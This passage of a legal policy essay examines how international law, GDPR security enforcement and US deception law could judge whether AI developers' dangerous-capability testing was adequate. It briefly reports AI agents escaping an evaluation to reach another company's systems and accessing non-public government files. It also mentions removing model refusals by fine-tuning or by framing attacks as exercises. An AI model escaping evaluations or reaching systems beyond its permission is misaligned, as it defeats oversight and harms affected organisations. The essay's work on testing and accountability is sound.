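These factors have produced definite requirements mainly for procedure. A state must have laws that cover private companies, enforce them, assess major projects in advance, and sometimes notify and consult its neighbours. The law has not settled how thorough an assessment must be. For seabed mining, most of the details come from the technical recommendations of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates it. This suggests that courts expect a specialised regulator to provide the details.

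The court came closest to judging the level of effort when it discussed the climate plans that states write for themselves under the Paris Agreement. It held that states don't have "unfettered discretion" over what the plans contain. They must do their utmost to make each plan reflect their "highest possible ambition" and then use best efforts to carry it out. Developers also write their own frontier AI frameworks under SB 53. But the court relied on the treaty's wording about ambition, and SB 53 has no similar wording.

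### A duty on governments, usually broken by inaction

This duty binds only states, so an AI developer can't break it. If a model from an American company helped criminals attack a French hospital, France could complain that the United States had failed to regulate the company, but the hospital couldn't use the rule to sue the developer. The duty affects developers through the laws their governments pass. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice required such laws to cover private operators and to come with effective monitoring and enforcement.

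The older cases are also weak precedents on how good a state's efforts must be, because the states that lost had usually done almost nothing. Britain let the *Alabama* leave, and Albania gave the approaching ships no warning. Iran, which lost its case in 1980, had failed to protect the American embassy in Tehran from the militants who seized it. Serbia couldn't show that it had taken any step to prevent the massacre. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay had assessed and monitored the project, and Argentina failed to prove a lack of diligence in preventing pollution. Argentina won only on its claim that Uruguay hadn't properly informed and consulted it.

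A dispute over capability testing would look more like *Pulp Mills*, because the developer would have tested its model and the regulator would have read the results. International courts have rarely had to decide whether that kind of effort was good enough.

### Whether states owe due diligence over advanced AI

No international court seems to have ruled on whether this duty covers AI, but several writers argue that it already does. Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, start from the position that international law applies to AI by default. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that states "arguably" owe care when they allow companies to develop AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. The duty would cover harm to people and companies abroad, whether an agent malfunctioned or someone misused it. The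 post also recommends rigorous testing before and after release, but as good policy rather than something a court has required.

Just Security acknowledges two difficulties. An AI agent's actions don't count as those of a state, and states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, whereas agents can be unpredictable. The first is less serious than it looks, because due diligence makes a state responsible for its own failure to act. Britain was held responsible for failing to stop the *Alabama*, even though the ship wasn't a British warship.

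The second difficulty has shrunk in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government statistics portal, although a review found it had not accessed sensitive personal data. A government that hosts companies like OpenAI can now hardly claim that it was unforeseeable for an AI system to break into a foreign network.

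*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) goes further, arguing that states must regulate the risk that AI causes human extinction. It bases this duty on the human right to life combined with precaution, which it treats as a general principle of international law. That status is open to doubt, because in 2011 the seabed chamber found only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.

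The 2025 climate opinion, which came out four months after Druzin and colleagues' article, offers an easier argument. The judges treated precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires, so it needn't be a separate principle. But they called the climate standard stringent because the science was settled, and Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists have no consensus on extinction from AI. The argument is stronger for hacking, the kind of danger in the example test, because the evidence is much better.

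For military AI, the argument can rest on a treaty, which is a firmer legal basis. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. Opinio Juris' *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026) interprets this as a duty to take all reasonable measures against foreseeable violations, from a system's design to its use. That duty wouldn't cover a commercial model that criminals use in peacetime.

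The main objection is that most of the detailed rules come from environmental law. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned fellow members of the International Law Commission that applying those rules elsewhere could distort them. Another group of international lawyers had abandoned a similar project because it couldn't find a workable method. States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. UNIDIR notes that a UN expert group adopted it in 2015 only as a voluntary norm, and that the group's 2021 report imposes no duty to monitor all activity on a country's networks.

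This objection is strong against the "stringent" standard and compulsory impact assessments. It is weaker against the basic duty, since the *Alabama* and Albanian cases did not concern the environment. Oyarzábal himself thinks that better technology increases what a state ought to know. The United States, which has leading AI companies and its own government testers, would then be expected to know more than a country that only buys access to the models.

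### The example test a year later

Suppose the regulator accepted the March 2026 test, and in March 2027 it accepts the same procedure for a similar new model. The developer again leaves out steps A and B. It also leaves out step C, although that method has been public for nine months.

This can be a failure of diligence even if the wording of the law has not changed. The method in step C is new technical knowledge, and step A is a readily available technology that the regulator should have expected even in 2026. The summer's incidents have made an attack look more likely. If the regulator is the AI Office, it can learn about step B from other companies' Model Reports and, on the reasoning of the climate opinion, has a duty to look. The passage from the Danube case would extend this to the first model, which is still on sale on the basis of a 30% score.

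The seabed chamber's way of updating old rules would add little to Article 55 of the AI Act, because "state of the art" already moves with the field. It would add more to SB 53, which has no such phrase, but a Californian court is unlikely to use it to expand a statute that carries penalties. The international cases also show that a regulator's own approval can go out of date. A regulator that simply repeated last year's decision would be closer to the British officials of 1862, but one that reviewed the new methods, asked why the developer had left them out and then made a debatable choice would probably have done enough.

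Even then, another country might have no claim until harm occurred. In *Bosnia v Serbia* the court held that a state breaks the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually happens, and a court might take the same view of an AI attack. A state can break a procedural duty without causing unlawful harm, as Uruguay did when it failed in its duty to inform Argentina, even though the court found no unlawful pollution. If capability tests became compulsory, as impact assessments did, a state that required no test could be in breach before any attack, while one that accepted a poor test might not be.

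## How data protection regulators decide that security fell below the state of the art

Unlike international courts, data protection regulators regularly decide whether a serious effort was good enough, and they judge technology that, like AI, changes quickly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures that take account of the "state of the art". When hackers steal the data, a regulator has to work out what the organisation should have done beforehand. Its published decisions show what evidence it used.

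### State of the art, cost and risk in the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR requires an organisation to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep data secure. In choosing them, the organisation must consider the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of its data processing, and the risk to people. Where appropriate, the measures include regular security testing. Article 25 requires the organisation to consider the same factors when it designs a system and for as long as it uses that system.

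Article 32's wording is weaker than that of the AI rules because it makes the state of the art only one of several factors, including cost. A company with solid but unremarkable security may well comply with Article 32, but the Code requires its signatories to meet a higher standard than that in elicitation.

In its Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says that the state of the art changes as technology progresses. Organisations have to keep up, because a measure that once gave enough protection can become inadequate. Recognised standards and certifications can indicate the current level. In a footnote, the Board suggests the *Kalkar* decision as a basis for defining "state of the art" and places the term at the middle of the three German levels, as the most effective technology on the market. An organisation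 needn't spend a disproportionate amount if a cheaper measure works, but the Board doesn't accept cost as a reason to do nothing.

TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, has tried to turn this into a method. Its guideline on the state of the art, which it published in English with the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA in 2019, rates each security measure on two scales: how far experts recognise it, and how far it has been proven in practice. Answers to a set of questions determine the measure's position on a chart. Measures low on both scales are still at the research stage, those high on both have become generally recognised rules, and the state of the art lies between them.

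One could rate elicitation methods in the same way. Step A would probably land in the middle region or above it, since the scaffold had been public for eight months. Step B would be harder to place because two companies had used it but outsiders had seen no results. Older measures tend to rate higher on both scales, which is an obvious weakness for AI because a new technique that doubles a model's score would start near the bottom. TeleTrusT's members also include companies that sell security products, which have an interest in what counts as state of the art.

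### British Airways and Marriott

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in Britain, which kept the GDPR's security rules after leaving the EU. In June 2018 an attacker logged in to British Airways' remote access system with a password stolen from a cargo contractor's employee. The account had no multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker then broke into the wider network and found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file. The attacker also altered the airline's website, which for 15 days sent customers' card details to a site with a similar name. The airline learned of the theft from a third party.

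The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020) divides the attack on British Airways (BA) into eight steps and lists measures that would have prevented or limited each one. For the login, any one of multi-factor authentication (MFA), a list of approved internet addresses, or a different kind of secure connection would have been appropriate. To show that BA should have known this, the regulator cited American guidance on MFA from 2016 and British guidance on the risks from suppliers. For the second step, it cited a 2016 paper on how to lock down the remote access software, co-written by the software's maker, Citrix.

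The most damaging document was British Airways' (BA's) own October 2017 policy, which required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for all remote access. 13 of the 243 applications on the system didn't have it. BA said it had assessed the risk of these exceptions but couldn't find the assessment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) described MFA and its alternatives as mature and available "without excessive cost". Several other missing measures came with the Microsoft software that BA already used.

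BA objected that the regulator was applying hindsight and an unduly high standard. The ICO agreed that it had to avoid reasoning purely with hindsight, that BA didn't have to take every measure on the list, and that some of the guidance was not prescriptive. But the attacker had used well-known techniques, and BA could have found the weaknesses. To show that breaking out of Citrix was a known problem, the notice links to a Citrix blog post from April 2019, more than seven months after the attack ended. This didn't affect the outcome because the 2016 paper had already described the problem, but a seven-month gap could matter a great deal in a field like AI.

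The ICO's comments on BA's security testing apply most directly to AI. The ICO thought BA would probably have found many of the problems if it had simulated an attacker who already had access to the network. BA's testers had apparently relied too much on the outer defences. A developer that tests only the version of a model with refusal training makes a similar mistake, because it doesn't find out what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals.

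Hackers entered the Starwood hotel group's systems in 2014, before Marriott bought the group, and Marriott did not detect them until September 2018. The infringement ran from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice*. Hunton (2020) lists among the failures poor monitoring of privileged accounts and databases, and a failure to harden servers (make them less vulnerable to attack). Marriott had encrypted only some passport numbers.

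The ICO again relied on public documents. It concluded that, given official British guidance on using several layers of security, Marriott "ought to have been aware" of the need for them (quoted by Pinsent Masons). Marriott could point to the payment card industry's security standard, but the ICO said that guidance on one type of data doesn't reduce a company's responsibility for the rest (Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020)). An AI developer that follows a respected standard for one benchmark could expect the same answer about dangers the benchmark doesn't cover.

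### Advanced and Capita

Advanced supplies software to Britain's health service. In August 2022 hackers entered Advanced's health and care network through a Citrix login that lacked multi-factor authentication, disrupted the NHS 111 medical helpline, and stole data on 79,404 people, including instructions for getting into the homes of 890 of them. They probably took control of the network through Zerologon, a Windows flaw with the maximum severity score. Microsoft had released a patch for it two years earlier.

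The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) on Advanced considers the state of the art and cost under separate headings. To assess the state of the art, the regulator compared the company's practice with an international security standard and with Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certification scheme that required companies to install critical updates within 14 days. For multi-factor authentication (MFA), it cited Citrix guidance from 2016 and government guidance from 2018. To assess cost, it looked at what Advanced already had. The company was scanning its corporate network for weaknesses, but not its health and care network. It had built and tested an MFA system in spring 2021 but had not rolled it out, partly because it thought customers would resist. The ICO inferred that cost was unlikely to have been the obstacle.

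Advanced had protected about 95% of the personal data on that network with MFA, but the attacker got in through the part without MFA and reached everything. The regulator had similarly rejected BA's request to consider its security as a whole. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing that a weak hacking test was a small part of a thorough testing programme.

Capita, an outsourcing company, lost data on more than 6.6 million people in March 2023 after an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. A security alert went off within 10 minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the device, according to the ICO. The company's own target was one hour. Capita argued that its targets were irrelevant because they weren't legal or contractual duties, but the ICO rejected this argument, Mondaq reports.

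The other failure was that Capita hadn't divided its administrator accounts into tiers, a measure that stops a hacker who captures a minor account from reaching the most powerful ones. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) on Capita relies on government guidance from 2018 and 2020, Microsoft's advice and a set of industry controls. It cites a version of those controls from June 2024, after the attack, but explains that they had required control of administrator accounts since 2015. Clifford Chance (2025) points out that Capita's own penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack a system to find its weaknesses, had revealed the problem at least three times.

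| Company | Main missing measures | Documents the regulator used | Cost or availability | Fine (first proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways, 2020 | MFA, restricted access, safe password storage | US and British guidance; Citrix paper; BA's own policy | Mature; some tools already in BA's software | £20m (£183.4m) |
| Marriott, 2020 | Monitoring, server hardening, full encryption | British and US security standards | Marriott already encrypted part of the data | £18.4m (£99.2m) |
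| Advanced, 2025 | Scanning, patching, MFA | International standard; Cyber Essentials; Citrix guidance | Scanner in use elsewhere; MFA built but not rolled out | £3.1m (£6.1m) |
| Capita, 2025 | Tiered administrator accounts, fast response to alerts | British guidance; Microsoft's advice; Capita's tests and targets | A project to control privileged accounts existed | £14m (£45m) |

The regulator reduced the fines for reasons that had little to do with the security standard. Advanced and Capita settled, and the pandemic had hurt the airline and the hotel group. ITPro's *Marriott International fined £18.4m for 2014 data breach* reports that the regulator reduced Marriott's fine to £22.4 million and then took off a further £4 million because of Covid. WiredGov's *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million* quotes a policy under which a company's ability to pay affects the size of its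 fine, which is different from letting a poorer company take fewer precautions.

### Whether regulators punish only old and cheap omissions

In January 2026 France's regulator, the CNIL, fined the telecoms companies Free Mobile and Free a total of €42 million after an attacker accessed data on 24 million subscriber contracts in October 2024. It found that the login to the staff's remote access network wasn't robust enough and that the companies' systems for detecting unusual activity were ineffective. The CNIL regarded a robust login and effective detection as basic measures that would have made the attack harder.

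Alston & Bird names two more British cases from 2025 with similar failings, against the law firm DPP Law and the genetic testing company 23andMe. The failings in both included missing multi-factor authentication.

All these measures were well established by the time of the attacks, but not all were easy to put in place. Reorganising the administrator accounts of a company as large as Capita is a long and disruptive job, and the ICO accepted that comprehensive monitoring of a network as large as BA's might be complex. Ropes & Gray concludes from the Capita case that "cost and complexity do not excuse delay". It also notes that the regulator judged Capita by the standard for large organisations with their own security specialists. Whether a measure has long been published is therefore a more reliable guide to the regulator's decisions than whether it is cheap or easy. A company with enough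 time and expertise may have to take expensive or complex measures too.

None of these regulators had to decide what the forefront of security required. Under the heading "State of the Art", the ICO concluded that Advanced had fallen short of "accepted industry standards" on MFA, which it called best practice. In the Code, best practice is the level below the state of the art. The British decisions are therefore good precedents for punishing a developer that doesn't do what its industry recommends, but they offer little guidance on a developer that follows those recommendations and still misses a dangerous ability.

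This may be partly because regulators usually investigate after a successful attack, and attackers prefer easy, well-known weaknesses. Cases in which a sophisticated new technique defeats excellent security are rarer and less attractive to prosecute. The AI Office will receive Model Reports before anything has gone wrong, so it is more likely than these regulators to see tests that are competent but not the best available.

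Judges also haven't scrutinised the reasoning much. BA didn't admit liability, but it didn't appeal either, and Advanced and Capita gave up their right to appeal when they settled. Capita had complained that the law was uncertain, an argument an AI developer would surely repeat, but no court ruled on it.

### What a later, higher score would prove

In December 2023, in case C-340/21, the European Court of Justice considered how far a data breach counts as evidence of inadequate security. Hackers had stolen data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax authority and published it online. One of those people sued for compensation, fearing that someone would misuse the data.

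The court held that a successful attack isn't enough to show that the security was inadequate. The GDPR requires appropriate measures, and these can still fail. National courts must assess the actual measures against the risks. But in a claim for compensation, the organisation must prove that its security was appropriate, because the GDPR makes it responsible for demonstrating compliance. The organisation also can't escape liability merely because a criminal caused the damage.

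Suppose that in May 2026 an outside researcher gets the model to score 58% on the example test, where the developer had reported 30%. This result proves that the March test understated the model's ability, whereas a break-in may be partly due to luck. By analogy with the Bulgarian case, the higher score still doesn't prove that the March test was inadequate. If the same burden of proof applied, the developer would have to show that its choices in March were appropriate.

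Advanced couldn't show that it had installed the Zerologon patch, partly because rebuilding its servers had erased the evidence, and the ICO counted the lack of proof against it. It is uncertain whether a regulator could treat an AI provider the same way, because Article 55 of the AI Act has no general accountability clause like the GDPR's. But providers do have to document their adversarial testing, so a regulator could reasonably treat missing records as a sign of a poor test.

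The BA notice suggests that the regulator would examine the researcher's result by listing every difference between the two tests and asking, for each one, whether a document published before March 2026 had recommended it and what it would have cost. If the researcher used the scaffold from step A, that part of the gap would count against the developer, but any part due to a trick the researcher invented in April would not. BA also argued that the attacker might have found another way in if one route had been closed, and the ICO replied that this didn't make the missing measures any less appropriate. Likewise, a developer couldn't defend a careless test by arguing that better methods would have exposed the same ability sooner or later.

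### Published guidance for capability testing

AI developers already have some of the kinds of guidance that the regulators used, including the Code's appendices and the AI Security Institute's research on token budgets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published elicitation guidelines in 2024 that distinguish real limits on a model's ability from "spurious" failures, such as refusals, that a tester could remove. A model provider's advice on running its own model, such as OpenAI's explanation of the two settings that lowered its model's score on a puzzle game, is the closest equivalent to a Citrix manual. Each company also has its own framework, which a regulator could use as the ICO used BA's policy.

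These documents are less specific than their security counterparts. Cyber Essentials gave Advanced 14 days to install an update for any flaw above a certain severity score, and official advice recommended scanning for weaknesses at least once a month, so the regulator had little to interpret. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example, and developers have no equivalent severity score for deciding when a new scaffold is important enough to require a fresh test.

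Official advice on a scaffold could soon be out of date, whereas multi-factor authentication still worked years after it became standard. Some advice is also hard to publish safely, because detailed instructions for removing a model's refusals would help attackers as well as testers. The AI Office could send such instructions to developers privately, which would be enough to show that the developers knew about the methods.

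### Steps A and B by the regulators' method

Step A resembles the patch that Advanced had not installed. It was cheap and public, and the Code already asked testers to match scaffolds in common use. One difference is that Microsoft and a government agency had both told companies to install the Zerologon patch, while the example includes no such recommendation for the scaffold. If the only evidence for the scaffold came from a research paper and some enthusiastic users, the developer could argue that nobody had established its value. As under the inward yardstick, that argument would fail if the developer used the scaffold elsewhere, because the regulators gave great weight to a company's failure to use measures it already had.

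For step B, the rivals' unpublished tests would add little. The useful documents are the Code's provision on access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, METR's advice on refusals, and the developer's own promise of testing that matches skilled attackers. That promise is evidence of what the developer itself thought appropriate, as BA's policy on remote access was, though BA's policy was more precise. The $400,000 cost is a better argument against step B than cost was against any of the security measures missing at BA, but Capita's experience suggests that a large company can't rely on that argument for long.

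The developer might not have needed to run all of step B. BA could have secured its logins in any of three ways, and a regulator would probably also accept a simpler way to deal with refusals. The developer could have read the transcripts and counted the tasks the model declined, which would have taken very little effort. If there were hardly any, it would have had a documented reason to skip step B. If there were many, it would have known that the 30% score was unreliable, and it should then have run step B or treated the declined tasks as ones the model could solve. A developer that did neither would be in much the same position as Capita after its penetration tests, with a warning in its own files and no good explanation for ignoring it.

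## Enforcing safety commitments that companies wrote themselves

The British regulator used British Airways' own policy on remote access to help show that the airline's security was inadequate, but the legal standard still came from the GDPR. SB 53 goes further by making the developer's own text the standard. The closest precedents are therefore American cases about companies that made false claims about their products or their security. They help show which promises a court will enforce and which are too vague.

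### How SB 53 makes a company's text binding

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, two months before the example test. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document that meets the law's requirements;
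- makes a banned false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident; or
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The law also bars smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

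The ban on false statements has two parts. The first covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It isn't limited to official documents, so a blog post could count. The second covers what a large developer says about how it follows its framework. Both parts exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest but careless statement isn't exempt.

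The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly believed it had followed its framework can still owe a penalty, though the court would presumably set a lower one.

The bill was originally stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good faith exception, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors.

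Without audits, the Attorney General has to learn of violations in other ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. In the example test, SB 53 would protect an employee who ran the hacking tasks and reported the missing steps, but not an outside contractor who did the same.

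### What makes a claim deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if a company makes a claim or leaves something out in a way that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and if the claim or omission is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered a loss.

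In its 2014 case against Snapchat, the FTC objected to the messaging app's claim that photos and videos disappeared forever after a few seconds. Recipients could keep them indefinitely by opening them in other companies' apps, which were easy to find, and a security researcher had warned Snapchat about this. The FTC judged the claim by what a recipient with common tools could do, rather than by what Snapchat's own app did. This is also the right way to judge a claim about what attackers could get out of an AI model.

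The FTC's case against Zoom was more technical. The two sides settled in November 2020, and the FTC made the settlement final in early 2021. Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which means that only the people in a call can decode it. According to the FTC, Zoom kept keys that could have let it decode customers' meetings. Zoom had also promised 256-bit encryption but used a weaker kind. These terms have fairly settled meanings among engineers, so the FTC could compare the claims with the software without having to show that anyone had listened in.

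A smaller case is closer to capability testing. DoNotPay sold an AI service it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so a company that claims its product matches an expert needs evidence for the comparison. A developer that claims its tests match skilled attackers would need similar evidence.

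All three companies settled, so no judge tested the FTC's reasoning. The settlements also show a weakness in section 5, which generally doesn't let the FTC fine a company for a first deception. Snapchat and Zoom paid nothing and agreed to improve their practices and accept outside assessments. Two of the five commissioners voted against the Zoom settlement, and one of them complained that it gave users no help and required no payment from Zoom. The FTC can fine a company that then breaks an order, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 order. SB 53 allows a penalty for the first violation, though a far smaller one.

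### Specific claims and empty praise

Companies also make statements too vague to prove false. American lawyers call this puffery, and courts generally won't hold a company liable for it because a reasonable person wouldn't rely on it. A judge had to separate puffery from fact in a case against SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian hackers used to reach thousands of its customers in 2020.

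The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security in October 2023. The company had stated on its website that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed for their jobs. The SEC alleged that many employees had far more access than that, and that an internal presentation had described the access to critical systems as inappropriate.

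In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the website statement continue. He dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts, in which SolarWinds had praised its own commitment to security, because he considered this praise puffery. He also rejected claims about how the company had described the attack after discovering it, partly because they relied on hindsight.

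The ruling didn't establish that SolarWinds had lied, because at that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before any trial. It said it had used its discretion and that its decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The ruling still shows how a judge separated a claim that internal records could contradict from one they couldn't.

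For capability testing, the difference might look like this:

| Promise in a framework | Evidence that would prove it false | Could a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We are deeply committed to rigorous testing" | Almost none | Very unlikely |
| "We use industry-leading elicitation" | A comparison with rivals, if anyone could get the data | Doubtful |
| "Our testing matches skilled attackers" | Proof that such attackers use methods the tests left out | Probably |
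| "We test a version without refusal training for 20 working days" | The developer's own test records | Yes |

The last promise is the easiest to enforce but not necessarily the safest. A developer could keep it by spending 20 days on a poor test. The promise about skilled attackers covers methods invented after the developer wrote it, so it gets stricter as attackers improve.

### What would prove the promise in the example test false

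To prove that the developer in the example broke its promise to match skilled attackers, the Attorney General would have to show what such an attacker could do in March 2026.

Step A is the easiest to prove. The scaffold was public, and an expert could testify that a competent hacker would have found it. If criminals had discussed the scaffold online before the test, that would be even better evidence.

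Step B is harder to judge. An attacker who can download a model can remove its refusals by further training. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the attacker has to trick it instead, for example by presenting a break-in as a school exercise. The promise may therefore not have required the exact test that the two rivals used. But a skilled attacker wouldn't give up at the first refusal, so if the developer made no attempt to get round refusals, its test didn't match what such an attacker would do. Leaving out step C broke no promise, because attackers didn't know of the method in March.

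A break-in after release would be weaker evidence than these comparisons, because the hacker might have used a method from June.

The developer would have two reasonable defences:

- *The meaning of the promise.* "Skilled attackers" could mean a lone professional with a small budget or the team of ten that the Code describes elsewhere. The developer would choose the weaker attacker. This helps with step B more than with step A, because even a lone professional can download a free scaffold.
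- *The scope of the law.* SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, which covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The developer could argue that a promise about human attackers isn't part of its framework in the legal sense. The Attorney General could answer that one test measures the skills needed for both, and that the developer itself put the promise in the framework.

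Good faith matters when the developer publishes its transparency report. Suppose the report states that the developer tested the model as its framework requires. If the testers had listed the attackers' methods they knew of and explained why ten days was enough, the statement might be honest and reasonable even though a court later disagreed. If a tester had written in an email that real attackers would use the better scaffold, the developer would find it hard to claim the good-faith exception. The missing steps would also have to make the statement *materially* misleading. Omitting step B clearly would, because that step would have taken the model over the danger threshold, but whether omitting step A would is open to argument.

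The penalty might not deter the developer. Skipping steps A and B saved it $450,000, and one violation costs at most $1 million. On those figures alone, skipping them would pay if the chance of a penalty was below 45%. If the court counted the poor test and the false report as two violations, that threshold would fall to 22.5%. Both thresholds are based on the maximum penalty and leave out what the developer earns by releasing the model sooner. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, the bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

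### Whether the law rewards vague promises

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises 20 days of testing and does only 15 has broken the law, but one that promises "appropriate" testing and does two days may not have.

Companies did weaken commitments in 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recalls a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They cited commercial pressure from investors and suppliers of computing power. Anthropic also attributed its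 change to competition, so the revision is poor evidence that SB 53 caused companies to weaken their commitments.

The way companies divide their commitments between documents is better evidence. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In May 2026 OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A company can make its ambitious promises in one document and its legally binding ones in another. This isn't necessarily cynical, because a statute and a research policy serve different purposes. But someone who reads only the ambitious document could easily overestimate what the company legally owes.

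The ban on false statements partly closes this gap. A false claim about how a company manages catastrophic risk can violate SB 53 even if it appears in a voluntary policy. But the ban works best for claims about what the company is already doing. If a company says it will run a test next year, means it, and later changes its mind, the original statement may not have been false. The duty to comply would cover that change of plan, but it applies only to the framework.

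Supporters of SB 53 could point to the ten subjects that every framework must cover. A developer must describe *how* it approaches each one, and "we assess our models rigorously" arguably doesn't do that. On that reading, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for failure to publish a compliant document. But nobody knows how much detail is enough. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and a developer would surely quote that. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the lack of set standards as an advantage, since companies can fill in the requirements as they establish best practices.

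Public pressure also limits how far a company can weaken its commitments. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so journalists and rivals can compare the new version with the old one. But the public may learn of the change only after it has taken effect, and the company may redact details to protect its trade secrets or security. Pressure also works better on a pledge that is easy to understand, such as a pledge to pause, than on a technical detail such as the choice of scaffold for a hacking test.

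These replies show that a framework can't be empty, but they give a company little reason to make a precise, expensive promise that its competitors haven't made.

### Audits under the state laws

An auditor could at least check whether a company had kept its promises. In February 2026 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the audit provisions he had given up might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)), but Illinois acted on audits before California did.

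| Law | Signed | Must developers have an audit? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | September 2025 | No | A duty to comply with one's own framework |
| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 | No | Similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315, Illinois | July 2026 | Yes, every year | The first compulsory independent audits of large frontier developers |
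| AB 1405, California | September 2026 | No | Compulsory registration for auditors |
| SB 813, California | September 2026 | No | A voluntary state credential for auditors |

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. The law's audits would probably catch the developer in the example, because an auditor could compare its promise about skilled attackers with its test records. They would do less about a developer that had promised only appropriate testing, because a company can pass a compliance audit by promising very little.

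California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require audits. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so this rule should cover audits of those frameworks. Mondaq reports that auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, which would help a court reconstruct an old test. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom moved some of the deadlines in both laws forward by about a year.

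Under these rules, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which is the most obvious conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has raised this problem, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Financial auditors face the same pressure, but they can check accounts against detailed accounting rules. An AI auditor who has only the client's own framework to go by is less able to resist that pressure.

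### Enforcement up to November 2026

Nobody seems to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and had treated its hacking ability as "High" under the company's safety framework as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

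OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work by themselves for long periods. The Attorney General hasn't announced any action on the complaint.

The dispute shows how much a company can gain from unclear drafting. A court might interpret the ambiguity against OpenAI because OpenAI wrote the framework. But if OpenAI's reading was reasonable, the good faith exception could protect its public statements that it had complied. OpenAI would still have to comply with the framework, and the court would have to decide what the framework meant.

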